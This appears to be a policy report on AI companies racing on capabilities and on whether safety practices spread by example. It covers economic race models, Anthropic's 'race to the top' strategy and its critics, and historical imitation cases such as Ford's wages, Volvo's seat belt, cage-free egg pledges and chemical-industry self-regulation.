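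A costly decision can also bring in customers, which is part of v. Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts in the days after it stood up to the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). But this example covers only a few days of downloads after a very public political dispute, so a company that quietly spends more on testing shouldn't expect the same response.

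### Why a narrow lead is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models how racing pressure affects safety when reputation plays no part. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

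A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. Enmity is 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins and 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, but the threat of being overtaken limits how safe it can be. Suppose it leads the second team by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the second team can catch up only by going down to 0.2, which gives it a 20% chance of a working AI and so a payoff of 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, also 0.2. If the leader were any safer, the second team would do better by cutting safety and overtaking. The leader therefore stays at 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If its lead were only 0.1, the chance would be 80%.

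In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1, so a company with a narrow lead over a rival it hates is dangerous even though it wins.

The risk of disaster also depends on the number of teams, what they know about capabilities, and the enmity between them. If capability and safety matter equally and enmity is at its maximum, the risk is 67% for two teams that know each other's capabilities and 83% for five. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving enmity reduces the risk for two fully informed teams from 67% to 42%.

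This model doesn't reward a team for being known as safe, so it can't produce a race to the top. It also assumes each team chooses its level of safety only once, whereas real companies can watch each other and respond.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets them do that. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, there is some risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If this risk is low, the only stable outcome of the kind the paper mainly studies is that both firms race. If it is high, racing is not stable, and the firms can settle into keeping pace with safety research. At intermediate risk, both outcomes are stable, much as in the adoption game at r = 2.

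In that middle range, the leading firm can't secure a slowdown just by slowing down itself. In one of their examples, a firm with a small lead moves only as fast as safety research until its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader ends up with 0.340 for each unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.345 if it had never slowed. By the same figures, it gets about 0.370 if the rival joins the slowdown. The leader therefore loses little from a failed attempt in this example, and should try if it thinks the rival has more than about a one-in-six chance of following. Real odds and losses could be very different, but slowing down first can be a reasonable risk.

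The two papers seem to disagree about openness. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams that know each other's capabilities are more dangerous than teams that know nothing, because the leader learns how much it must cut safety to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that hiding new models makes a slowdown harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide to a lasting agreement, since AI companies can respond to each other month after month. Armstrong and colleagues' result is still a good reason to worry about a company that has just learned that a rival is catching up.

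### One company's restraint and a rule for all

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three AI companies to estimate how much one company can achieve alone. Each company decides what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. The race starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Delay makes the race safer because it gives safety knowledge time to build up. A company that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a given rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any company wipes out what all three stand to gain.

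According to Gan's first main result, the three companies deciding together would accept a month's delay if it cut cumulative hazard by 0.0025. Cumulative hazard measures total danger and is 1.39 when everyone races. A company deciding alone would want a cut of 0.083, 33 times as much.

The difference has two causes. Each company counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds, and each can take the prize from the others by arriving sooner. These causes roughly correspond to g and r in the adoption game. With both at work, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. It would be 12% if speed didn't affect who won the prize, and 33% if it did but each company counted all the danger from its own research. Under a common rule that deals with both causes, it would be 6%.

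The second result is that adding companies makes each one race harder, at least if the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on how many companies there are. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two racing companies to 75% with three and 81% with four. The third is that the race would slow to the coordinated pace if every company immediately published all its findings on capabilities, since none could then get ahead. But real companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

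The table shows the chance of catastrophe when one company limits its capability research and when all three do. Without a limit, each company uses 50% of its computing power for this research.

| Limit on capability research | One company keeps to it | All three keep to it | Share of the full reduction that one company achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% of computing power | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
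| 10% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

When one company nearly stops, its rivals slow down too, from 50% to 35%. Each rival now has a better chance of winning, so it gains a little less from extra speed. But the rivals' response is small and accounts for only about a fifth of the fall in cumulative hazard. The rest comes from the restrained company's own slowdown.

Gan chose these inputs to illustrate a scenario. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan tuned the contest so that companies would spend 50% of their computing power on research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, a common rule would cut it to about 4%, a much smaller reduction, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size. Gan's companies also gain nothing from recruits, customers or reputation, so v and h are both zero, and the 27% is what a restrained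 company achieves without those benefits.

Competition can also undo part of the benefit of a practice that every company has adopted. In the model, if all three companies raised their safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power, they would increase capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. If they also followed a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4%. Gan expects that the White House accord of September 2026 will not slow the race, since it covers audits and internal controls but sets no limit on speed.

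### The race to the top

Anthropic's strategy depends on rewards these racing models leave out. In his September essay, Amodei says the aim is to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and to make safety something companies compete on. He calls this a race to the top, and insists that it doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

Amodei expects his strategy to work in several ways, which fit the adoption game fairly well. If Anthropic publishes a safety technique, other companies can use it without inventing it themselves, which lowers c. Responsible practices attract talented people, which raises v for companies that adopt them and h for those that don't. Detailed public analyses of risk improve outside scrutiny, which should raise h further. Amodei accepts that commercial competition can also drive a race to the bottom,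 and presents his strategy as a way to counter this.

Amodei admits that the strategy creates a tension. It works better for the leading company, which can do more to raise other companies' standards, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He writes that Anthropic has tried to manage this tension for six years and has made many mistakes, but that its record justifies the strategy overall.

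As evidence, Amodei offers decisions that lost Anthropic money or time, nine of which he listed in an October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. For example, Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Amodei thinks the delay probably used up much of a lead of several months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the listed decisions were costly, but suspects that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

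Even if Anthropic made all these sacrifices freely, the list would show only that it is willing to accept c and r. To show that the strategy works, Amodei would need a second list, of costly practices that rivals adopted because Anthropic had adopted them first. Some of his critics would accept a few entries on it. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), which is mostly hostile, accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

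### The critics' case

The simplest objection to setting an example at the frontier is that a company has to join the race to do it. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as well as to race to the top. Economic models mostly support the worry that adding racers increases the risk. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. In their model, above a certain number of firms, all of them keep racing even though each expects winning to do it more harm than good.

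In Gan's figures, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies racing, and 57% if a third joins and then almost stops its capability research. So even extreme restraint by the newcomer doesn't quite offset the danger it adds by entering. The gap is too small to rely on, and it might disappear under other assumptions about how danger grows with the number of companies. But it suggests that a company that joins the race to improve it has to do so mainly by getting others to copy its practices, because its own good behaviour isn't enough.

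Anthropic's defenders can reply that the race would have been just as competitive without it. If its founders and investors would otherwise have joined existing companies or started a less careful one, Anthropic took the place of other competition instead of adding to it. Nobody can directly check what they would have done, and this is probably the biggest gap in both sides' arguments.

The example may also be too weak. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate, in which case perfect imitation would leave every company inadequate. The disagreement is partly about how hard AI is to control. Amodei thinks careful work can make the risks of AI very small. If he is right, spreading Anthropic's practices is extremely valuable. If AI is much harder to control than he thinks, a norm based on those practices could even do harm, by making companies look responsible when they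 aren't safe.

*Don't rely on a race to the top* argues, more moderately, that competition may improve safety without getting every important company to adopt good enough practices. Meta, for example, published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. The essay recommends combining the race to the top with legal minimum standards. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute was harsher, telling Axios that the companies had stalled regulation for years and could have avoided the race by pushing to turn their voluntary commitments into law. In the adoption game, this corresponds to two companies at r = 4 turning down the rule that would have helped them both. His criticism applies less to Anthropic than to some of its rivals, because Anthropic supported California's Senate Bill 53.

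A company that follows this strategy may also become more willing to compromise on safety. Zarkesh (2026), who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, describes his departure in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. Employees who believe their company is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and Zarkesh thinks this made compromises on safety easier to justify. He writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable.

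In the adoption game, a company that thinks this way has a larger r than a purely commercial one, because it sees losing ground as bad for the world as well as for its profits. This is one former employee's account, and a company's strategy can change for good reasons. But the mechanism is plausible, and it doesn't require anyone to be insincere. So8res (2026) adds in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that a company that justifies building superintelligence by being safer than its competitors has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that force it to race.

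### Does a company have to be ahead to be copied?

Much of the argument for racing depends on the answer. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei called the forces behind the race to the top "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier. Constantin paraphrased this as a claim that the strategy works only at the frontier, which is stronger than what Amodei wrote. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei says it still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Calvin's list of complaints includes an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and according to Mowshowitz, Amodei agreed that it could have been handled better.

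A practice can spread from a company that is behind. In the best-known example of copying among AI companies, Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, when most people still considered OpenAI's GPT-4 the strongest model. Eleven other companies later published their own, though the promises made around the Seoul summit probably explain some of this.

Being ahead may still help a company get copied. In Rind and colleagues' study, the companies that others copied on staff welfare were older and more profitable, and had larger market shares. An AI company could lead in those ways, or in the eyes of job candidates, without having the best model. Rivals will copy it mainly if they notice what it does and lose something by being different. A strong second-placed company that competes with them for the same researchers probably meets both conditions.

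Slowing down is different because the leader sets the frontier, so a company in second place can't slow it alone. The leader can, but rivals gain more from ignoring its pause than anyone else's. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival joins the slowdown only after it has caught up, so the leader has to give up its lead to get cooperation. Armstrong and colleagues' result is consistent with this, since a larger lead lets a company do more for safety. According to CA23, Anthropic probably won't have even a month of lead left to use for safety when it matters most.

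Amodei's September plan makes a similar distinction. Anthropic committed on its own to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access to its systems and staff. He wrote that limits on the speed of progress would need coordination between companies and in some cases help from governments, although Anthropic later delayed one training run on its own. The case for staying in front is therefore much stronger for slowdowns than for evaluators or safety policies, but it holds only if the company will give up its lead when a slowdown requires it. Zarkesh's letter is most damaging on this point, because he found that the bar for any decision that might let Anthropic fall behind seemed disturbingly high.

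## How fast did other industries follow a leading company?

Ford, Volvo, McDonald's and IBM each made a well-known change that other companies are said to have copied. This took from two days to several decades. In some of these cases, other companies changed mainly because of a law, and in others the supposed leader wasn't the first company to act.

### Ford's five-dollar day

In 1913 Ford could not keep its workers. Raff and Summers (1986) report in *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* that 50,448 people left that year from a workforce that averaged 13,623, a turnover rate of 370%. This was high even for Detroit, where 200% was common. Most jobs took minutes to learn and were miserable, and on a typical day about a tenth of the workers didn't turn up.

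On January 5, 1914, Ford announced that it would cut the working day from nine hours to eight and raise minimum daily pay from about $2.34 to $5. The offer left out women and most men under 22, and Ford later required six months' service. Inspectors visited workers at home to check that they were clean, sober and saving money. Even Ford took a while to carry out its own announcement. Its personnel manager wrote that 69% of the workforce qualified within the first six months and 87% after a year.

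Turnover fell to 54% in 1914 and 16% in 1915, but not only because of higher pay. Three months before the announcement, Ford had raised wages by 15% and stopped foremen from firing people at will. A recession also made workers more eager to keep their jobs, and Raff and Summers cite an estimate that this alone could explain up to half of the first year's fall.

The scheme still seems to have paid for itself. Ford expected it to cost $10 million in 1914, about half of that year's projected profits, but profits rose from $27.1 million to $31.8 million. Raff and Summers estimate that productivity rose by 40% to 70%. Lower turnover explains little of that gain, since by their calculation it saved about 16 cents per worker per day, or 6% of the extra pay. People also worked harder. One foreman recalled that managers wanted twice as much work for twice the wages, so "we just simply turned up the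 speed of the lines". In *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford* (2009, the online version of a 1988 article), Raff rejects the usual theories of how high wages raise output and argues that Ford was trying to prevent collective action by its workers.

Rivals could see all this, but sudden doublings of pay still didn't become common. The treasurer of another car company told the *Detroit News* that Ford could employ only so many men, and the rest would have to work elsewhere at the prevailing wage. He had a point, since a week after the announcement 12,000 job seekers crowded around the plant in freezing weather, and the police turned a fire hose on them. Thousands more moved to Detroit. The historian Allan Nevins argued that Ford's offer helped the city's other carmakers because it gave them more people to hire.

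Ford's situation was the opposite of the recruitment pressure that Amodei describes in AI. A generous employer puts pressure on its rivals only if it takes workers they can't easily replace. Ford wanted people it could train in ten minutes, and far more of them applied than it could use. AI researchers are much scarcer, so this pressure is more plausible in AI than it would have been in Ford's industry.

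Ford could also afford the five-dollar day more easily than its competitors, and had more reason to pay it. Its annual profits had averaged 118% of its tangible assets over five years. Its competitors still built cars by older methods, so a slow or absent worker reduced their output less. When they adopted Ford's production methods, they raised wages too, according to a history of the industry that Raff and Summers cite. By 1928, 14 years after Ford's raise, carmakers paid almost 40% more than the rest of manufacturing, though some of that gap may have existed before 1914. The new methods explain the higher wages at least as well as Ford's example does, because they gave every company that adopted them the same reason to pay more.

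### Ford's five-day week

Ford's next famous change came in 1926, when it gave its factory workers Saturdays off. HISTORY.com's *Ford factory workers get 40-hour week* (2009) gives the date as May 1, while Time dates the announcement to September. Henry Ford said in an interview that October that the decision was "not sudden". For much of the previous three or four years, the company had run on five days and paid for five, and the change was that workers now received a full week's pay.

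Other employers had adopted a five-day week before Ford. In a December summary, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1926) reported a five-day week at 45% of the men's clothing establishments it had surveyed and at 42 of 70 paper box-board plants. Jenkins Brothers, a Connecticut valve manufacturer with about 700 workers, had closed on Saturdays since 1922, although its staff still worked 48 hours a week. Some New Hampshire textile mills seem to have had a five-day week too, according to the Library of Congress (2024). The economic historian Robert Whaples counts 32 large establishments with a five-day week by 1920 and at least 262 by 1927. Ford added scale, employing more than half of the roughly 400,000 Americans on a five-day week.

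Other big employers mostly objected to the five-day week. Elbert Gary, chairman of United States Steel, called it impractical in steel or any other business, and cited the commandment to labour for six days. A silk manufacturer thought no "sober-minded man" could believe that workers would produce as much in five days. But Ford predicted that the practice would become general within "a comparatively short time".

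Six years later, the five-day week was still rare. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1932) asked 44,025 establishments, with 3.8 million employees, whether they had permanently adopted it. Only 5.4% had done so for any of their workers, and the schedule covered 8.4% of employees, up from 5.6% a year earlier. Time's later claim that manufacturers all over the world followed Ford "before long" is hard to reconcile with these figures.

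The five-day week was far more common in Ford's own industry. In 1932, 67.2% of car workers had one, compared with 1.1% in iron and steel, and about a third of the five-day workers in the survey made cars. The bureau's earlier studies had found almost no five-day schedules in car plants. The survey doesn't name companies, and some of the 1932 plants were probably Ford's, but 136 car plants had adopted the schedule for their whole workforce. Ford's closest competitors therefore seem to have followed within six years, while most other industries did not. This is roughly what the rivalry theories of imitation predict.

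Unions had even more success in construction. In 1926, 6.6% of the union building workers surveyed had a five-day week all year round, and by 1932 more than 80% did. The workers won the shorter week through agreements with their own employers, so Ford had little to do with it.

The Great Depression then gave employers everywhere the same reason to shorten the week, which was to spread the available work among more people. About half of American employers had cut hours by 1932, according to Whaples. Time reported during the Depression that the five-day week had been spreading for three years, with support from unions, the American Legion and both main parties, and that its "whole purpose" was to share out employment. Henry Ford had argued that workers with free time would buy more. If employers had been following him, they would probably have given that reason.

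### What the law changed

The federal government soon made a voluntary movement closer to compulsory. Under a recovery programme that began in 1933, employers signed more than 2.3 million agreements that covered 16.3 million employees and promised a week of 35 to 40 hours. Grossman, in *Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938*, describes how employers who signed could display a blue eagle and the government expected patriotic customers to buy only from them. Industries also wrote binding codes, and about half of the employees under these codes had a 40-hour week.

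In May 1935 the Supreme Court struck the programme down. That year about 40% of government contractors, with 1.5 million employees, paid less or demanded longer hours than the codes had allowed. Contractors may have abandoned the standards unusually quickly, because the government had to give each contract to the lowest bidder. Even so, many employers had evidently kept hours short only because the codes required it.

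The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 brought the rule back. It set the standard week at 44 hours and required employers in covered industries to pay time and a half beyond that. The limit fell to 42 hours and then, from October 24, 1940, to 40, according to a 1939 article from VCU Libraries. At first the act covered industries with only about a fifth of the labour force. It regulated the number of hours worked, not the number of days, but someone who works eight hours a day from Monday reaches 40 hours on Friday.

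Isador Lubin, the commissioner of labour statistics, told Congress that cut-throat competition was forcing employers with high standards to exploit their workers to survive. This is the prisoner's dilemma from the adoption game, where a common rule leaves companies better off than their own restraint could. The average week in manufacturing fits his account. By Whaples's figures, it was about 51 hours in both 1920 and 1930, despite Ford's announcement in that decade. It then fell by a quarter, to 38 hours in 1940, during a decade of mass unemployment and federal rules.

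Unions deserve some credit for the law, but less than they often get. Leaders of the clothing unions wanted a strong act, but the heads of the two main union federations wanted to limit it to low-paid workers without unions, partly because they feared that a minimum wage would become a maximum. *Troubled passage* (Samuel, 2000) finds that opposition inside the labour movement delayed the act. In a survey of economic historians that Whaples reports, roughly two-thirds rejected the idea that unions were the main reason hours fell before the Depression, and over 80% agreed that the main cause was economic growth and the higher wages it brought.

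### Volvo's seat belt

Unlike Ford, Volvo gave its rivals its seat belt design. In 1958 its engineer Nils Bohlin applied for a patent on a belt that held both the chest and the hips and could be fastened with one hand. Volvo made it standard in the front seats of two models in the Nordic countries in 1959, and in all its cars by 1963. The company says it opened the patent to every carmaker immediately, while Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* places that decision around 1963.

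In the adoption game, opening a patent lowers c, the cost of following, but that wasn't enough to make everyone follow. By 1961 more than three-quarters of new cars in Sweden had seat belts of some kind, according to *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, an account by the German patent office (DPMA). Some of those cars were Volvo's own, but the change was still fast. American carmakers were much slower. A federal rule required lap and shoulder belts in the front seats of new cars from 1968, but it didn't specify a design, so many companies installed two separate belts, as AAA Northeast recounts. Three-point belts came into American cars only in the 1970s, according to slides by Kahane, a researcher at the US road safety agency, NHTSA, even though the design had been free for years.

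The delay was partly because customers didn't especially want belts. Even Volvo's buyers were sceptical at first, because the older two-point belts were awkward and gave poor protection. A rival that left the belt out in 1960 therefore lost few sales, and h, the harm to its reputation from holding out, was close to zero.

Fitting a belt also saves nobody unless someone wears it. A carmaker could implement its side of the practice perfectly and still leave most of the benefit unrealised, because the last step was up to the driver. Germany took that step in stages, which makes it possible to see what each one did:

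- From January 1974, all new cars had to have seat belts.
- In 1976 the law began to require people to wear them, but there was no fine for refusing.
- From August 1984, drivers who didn't wear a belt faced a fine of 40 marks. The share of people wearing one rose from about 60% to over 90%.

A jump that large, right after a small fine, is strong evidence that the fine caused it, because the belts in the cars and the legal duty to wear them had not changed.

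The United States reached high seat belt use more slowly. In 1984, New York became the first state to require people to wear belts, according to KION, a California news station. *The National Occupant Protection Use Survey*, by Polson, Werth and Enriquez, reports that ten years later 47 states had some kind of belt law, but only 58% of people wore belts. By 2025, 91.3% of adults in front seats did, according to NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026). NHTSA also found that more people wear belts in states where the police can stop a car for that reason alone. This comparison is weaker than the German one, since states that pass strict laws may have more careful drivers to begin with, but it supports the same conclusion.

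Volvo's main contribution was the seat belt's design, which gave regulators something that worked and that any company could build. Without it, a strict rule would have been harder to defend. Getting the belt into most cars, and then getting most people to wear it, took governments about 25 years in Germany and longer in America.

### McDonald's and cage-free eggs

On September 9, 2015, McDonald's announced that its restaurants in the United States and Canada would stop buying eggs from caged hens within ten years. The company used about two billion eggs a year in the United States. Burger King had made a similar pledge in 2012, as had the catering companies Sodexo and Aramark earlier in 2015, but McDonald's was the most famous of these companies, and many others followed. Taco Bell made its pledge in November, Wendy's in January 2016 and Walmart in April. By the end of 2016, around 200 American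 companies had made one.

Campaigners had a lot to do with this. Groups such as the Humane League, Mercy For Animals and the Humane Society of the United States approached companies one at a time. They usually began with a private request. If the company refused, they ran protests, advertisements and online campaigns against it until it gave in, then moved on to a competitor. Each pledge made the next one easier to win, because a company could no longer say that nobody in its position could afford it. In Granovetter's terms, the campaigners put pressure on holdouts to pledge before their thresholds were reached.

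The timing of the later pledges fits both explanations, that companies followed McDonald's and that they gave in to campaigners. The deadlines are a slightly better clue. Many of the later pledges, including those from Walmart and several other large grocers, had the same 2025 deadline that McDonald's ten-year plan implied, and there was no reason specific to eggs to choose that year. McDonald's probably set the terms that other companies considered safe and campaigners would accept, even where the campaigners supplied the pressure.

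How fully companies appear to have kept their cage-free egg pledges depends on what we count. McDonald's finished its American switch by the end of 2023, about two years early. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of campaign groups, reported in 2023 that companies worldwide had met 89% of the pledges due by 2022. That figure gives small and large restaurant chains equal weight, and it leaves out the big American grocers whose deadline was 2025.

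Egg producers switched to cage-free hens more slowly than companies had pledged. Less than a tenth of American laying hens were cage-free when McDonald's made its pledge, and about 40% were by 2024. Meeting every company's pledge on time would have required roughly two-thirds of the flock or more to be cage-free. Switching was harder for grocers than for restaurants because grocers sell eggs by the carton to shoppers who can see that eggs from caged hens are cheaper.

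Laws also account for part of the increase. Massachusetts voters in 2016 and California voters in 2018 approved bans on selling eggs from caged hens, and several other states passed similar laws. A farmer who builds a cage-free barn can sell eggs both in California and to McDonald's, so nobody can say exactly how many hens are cage-free because of a pledge. The pledges and the laws probably helped each other, since a company that has already promised to switch has less reason to fight a law that makes its competitors switch too.

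### Facial recognition and the police

In the fastest of these cases, two competitors followed the leader within three days. On May 25, 2020, a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and protests against police racism spread across the United States. On June 8, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. Amazon announced a pause in police use of its system, Rekognition, on June 10, and Microsoft made its own promise on June 11.

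Reporters often described these as the same decision, but the terms were quite different:

| | What it promised | When the promise would end | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | To stop offering general-purpose facial recognition to any customer | No end date | In 2023 it won a British government contract for a biometrics system that includes face matching, and said this was consistent with its promise |
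| Amazon | To stop police from using Rekognition, with exceptions for groups that look for missing and trafficked children | After one year | In May 2021 it extended the pause until further notice |
| Microsoft | Not to sell facial recognition to American police departments | When a national law grounded in human rights was in place | In 2024 it barred American police from using one of its AI services for facial recognition |

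IBM's promise was the broadest, but the words "general-purpose" left considerable room for exceptions. Amazon first committed to only one year, which made its promise look the weakest, but it later extended the promise indefinitely.

Floyd's murder and the protests are an obvious common cause. Civil liberties groups and researchers had also criticised the technology for years, especially for making more mistakes with darker-skinned faces, and Axon, the largest American maker of police body cameras, had decided in 2019 not to put facial recognition on them. So it is unlikely that IBM persuaded the other two companies that there was a problem, but it probably affected when they acted. All three waited through two weeks of protests, and then the other two acted within three days of IBM. If they had been reacting only to the protests, their announcements would probably have been more spread out.

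None of the three companies gave up much business. Microsoft said it had not been selling facial recognition to American police departments, and Amazon had few known police customers. The established suppliers to the police, including Clearview AI, NEC and Idemia, kept selling. Stopping would have cost them more, especially Clearview, whose main customers were police forces. A police department that lost access to Amazon's Rekognition could turn to one of these suppliers instead. The three companies were leaders in technology generally but not in this market, so the established suppliers had no reason to follow them.

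### What the comparison can and can't tell us

| Change | Who followed | How fast | How much happened in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford's five-dollar day, 1914 | Few companies directly | Car wages were well above other manufacturing by 1928 | 87% of Ford's own workers qualified after a year |
| Ford's five-day week, 1926 | Much of the car industry, but few others | Six years for carmakers; the 40-hour legal standard came in 1940 | 8.4% of surveyed employees in 1932 |
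| Volvo's three-point belt, 1959 | Eventually all carmakers | More than a decade in the United States | 58% of Americans wore belts in 1994 and 91% in 2025 |
| McDonald's egg pledge, 2015 | About 200 American companies | Just over a year | About 40% of American hens were cage-free by 2024 |
| IBM's exit from facial recognition, 2020 | Amazon and Microsoft, but not the established police suppliers | Two to three days | The promises largely held, but police could buy elsewhere |

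Faster changes seem to have been shallower, as the companies that moved within days had the least to change. But five cases are far too few to establish a rule, and they are not a fair sample, because people remember them for something that spread or that they believe spread.

Overlooking failures can greatly inflate leaders' apparent success rate. Suppose 50 companies set an example and rivals copy five of them. If historians remember all five successes but only two of the 45 failures, leaders would appear to succeed 71% of the time, when the true figure is 10%.

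Kellogg's six-hour day is one of the recorded cases in which other employers didn't follow a leading company. If they had, Kellogg's would probably be as famous for the six-hour day as Ford is for the weekend. The cereal company helped pioneer the schedule during the Depression, and in 1946, 87% of its female workers and 71% of its male workers voted to return to it. By 1957 only about a quarter of the staff still had it, mostly women, and the last department switched to eight hours in 1985, as Whaples recounts.

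A fairer test would start with the companies that moved first, whether or not others followed. A historian could take the 32 large establishments that had a five-day week by 1920 and check what each one's nearest competitors did over the next few years.

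## What made some industries' joint safety programmes work?

Besides setting an example, a leading company can join its rivals in a programme that commits the whole industry. American nuclear power companies did this after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and chemical companies did it after the Bhopal disaster of 1984. The nuclear programme has a much better reputation, although its effects are harder to measure.

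### Hostages of each other

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, but it made Americans afraid of every reactor in the country. Later that year the nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. INPO's founding chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee", which gave Joseph Rees the title of his 1994 book about the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*.

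Chemical executives felt the same way after December 1984, when gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. A vice president of Dow Chemical said the leak made clear that even the company with the best record in the world would suffer from another company's accident.

Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, checked this fear against the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations in the days after 92 industrial accidents between 1980 and 2000. Before Bhopal, the average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share price. Between Bhopal and 1989, it cost them about 1.1%. After 1989, when the industry started a joint programme called Responsible Care, the loss was negligible.

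Responsible Care therefore seems to have solved the problem that worried the executives. But an industry can protect its reputation by making its plants safer or by reassuring people about them. Barnett and King think much of the programme's effect came from reassurance, since member companies gave thousands of plant tours and coordinated what they told the public after an accident. Fading memories of Bhopal may also have helped, although Barnett and King found no gradual decline in the data.

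### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade group, required all its members to adopt Responsible Care. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices in areas such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and preparing for emergencies. Companies had to set up procedures, but they chose their own targets. For example, they had to keep reducing waste, but the code didn't specify by how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

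Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it. The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but it never did in the programme's first decade, an approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It held back partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other.

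*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with non-members, using emissions that about 1,500 companies reported to the US government for their 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. About a tenth of the companies were members, but they owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals because some are far more toxic than others. They based the weights on the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit each year, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that level.

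The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others of their type, and they improved no faster after joining. In the simpler analyses, they improved more slowly than non-members. This difference stopped being statistically significant when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Membership probably didn't speed up the fall in emissions, but the evidence that it slowed the fall is weaker.

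Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half in those years, so the association could have truthfully advertised a large improvement. Only the comparison with non-members suggests that Responsible Care didn't cause it. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by about two. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn campaigners' and regulators' attention to companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, or made the easiest cuts earlier.

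King and Lenox's main explanation is that membership worked as a "smoke screen". If nobody can tell good members from bad ones, bad companies gain the most from joining. This is symbolic adoption by a whole group, which is harder to spot than one company's empty promise.

The results for accidents are more encouraging. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. By one method, membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction. By another, it prevented only 0.66, which would be about a 15% reduction from the same starting point. Both methods found that membership reduced accidents, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Companies may have tried harder to prevent accidents than everyday pollution because explosions get more news coverage.

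From 2005 the trade association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, made its members pass audits by independent firms. The audits were meant to supply the outside checks that had been missing, but they don't seem to have reduced emissions or accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

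The auditors may have paid too much attention to procedures and too little to pollution. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Illustrating Progress & Performance*, they review records, visit workplaces and interview employees to see whether a company follows its management system and its own rules. A plant that pollutes heavily could presumably pass if its procedures were in order. King later became more positive about the programme, citing newer evidence in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that members are more likely to have management systems that reduce toxic waste.

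### How INPO inspects its members

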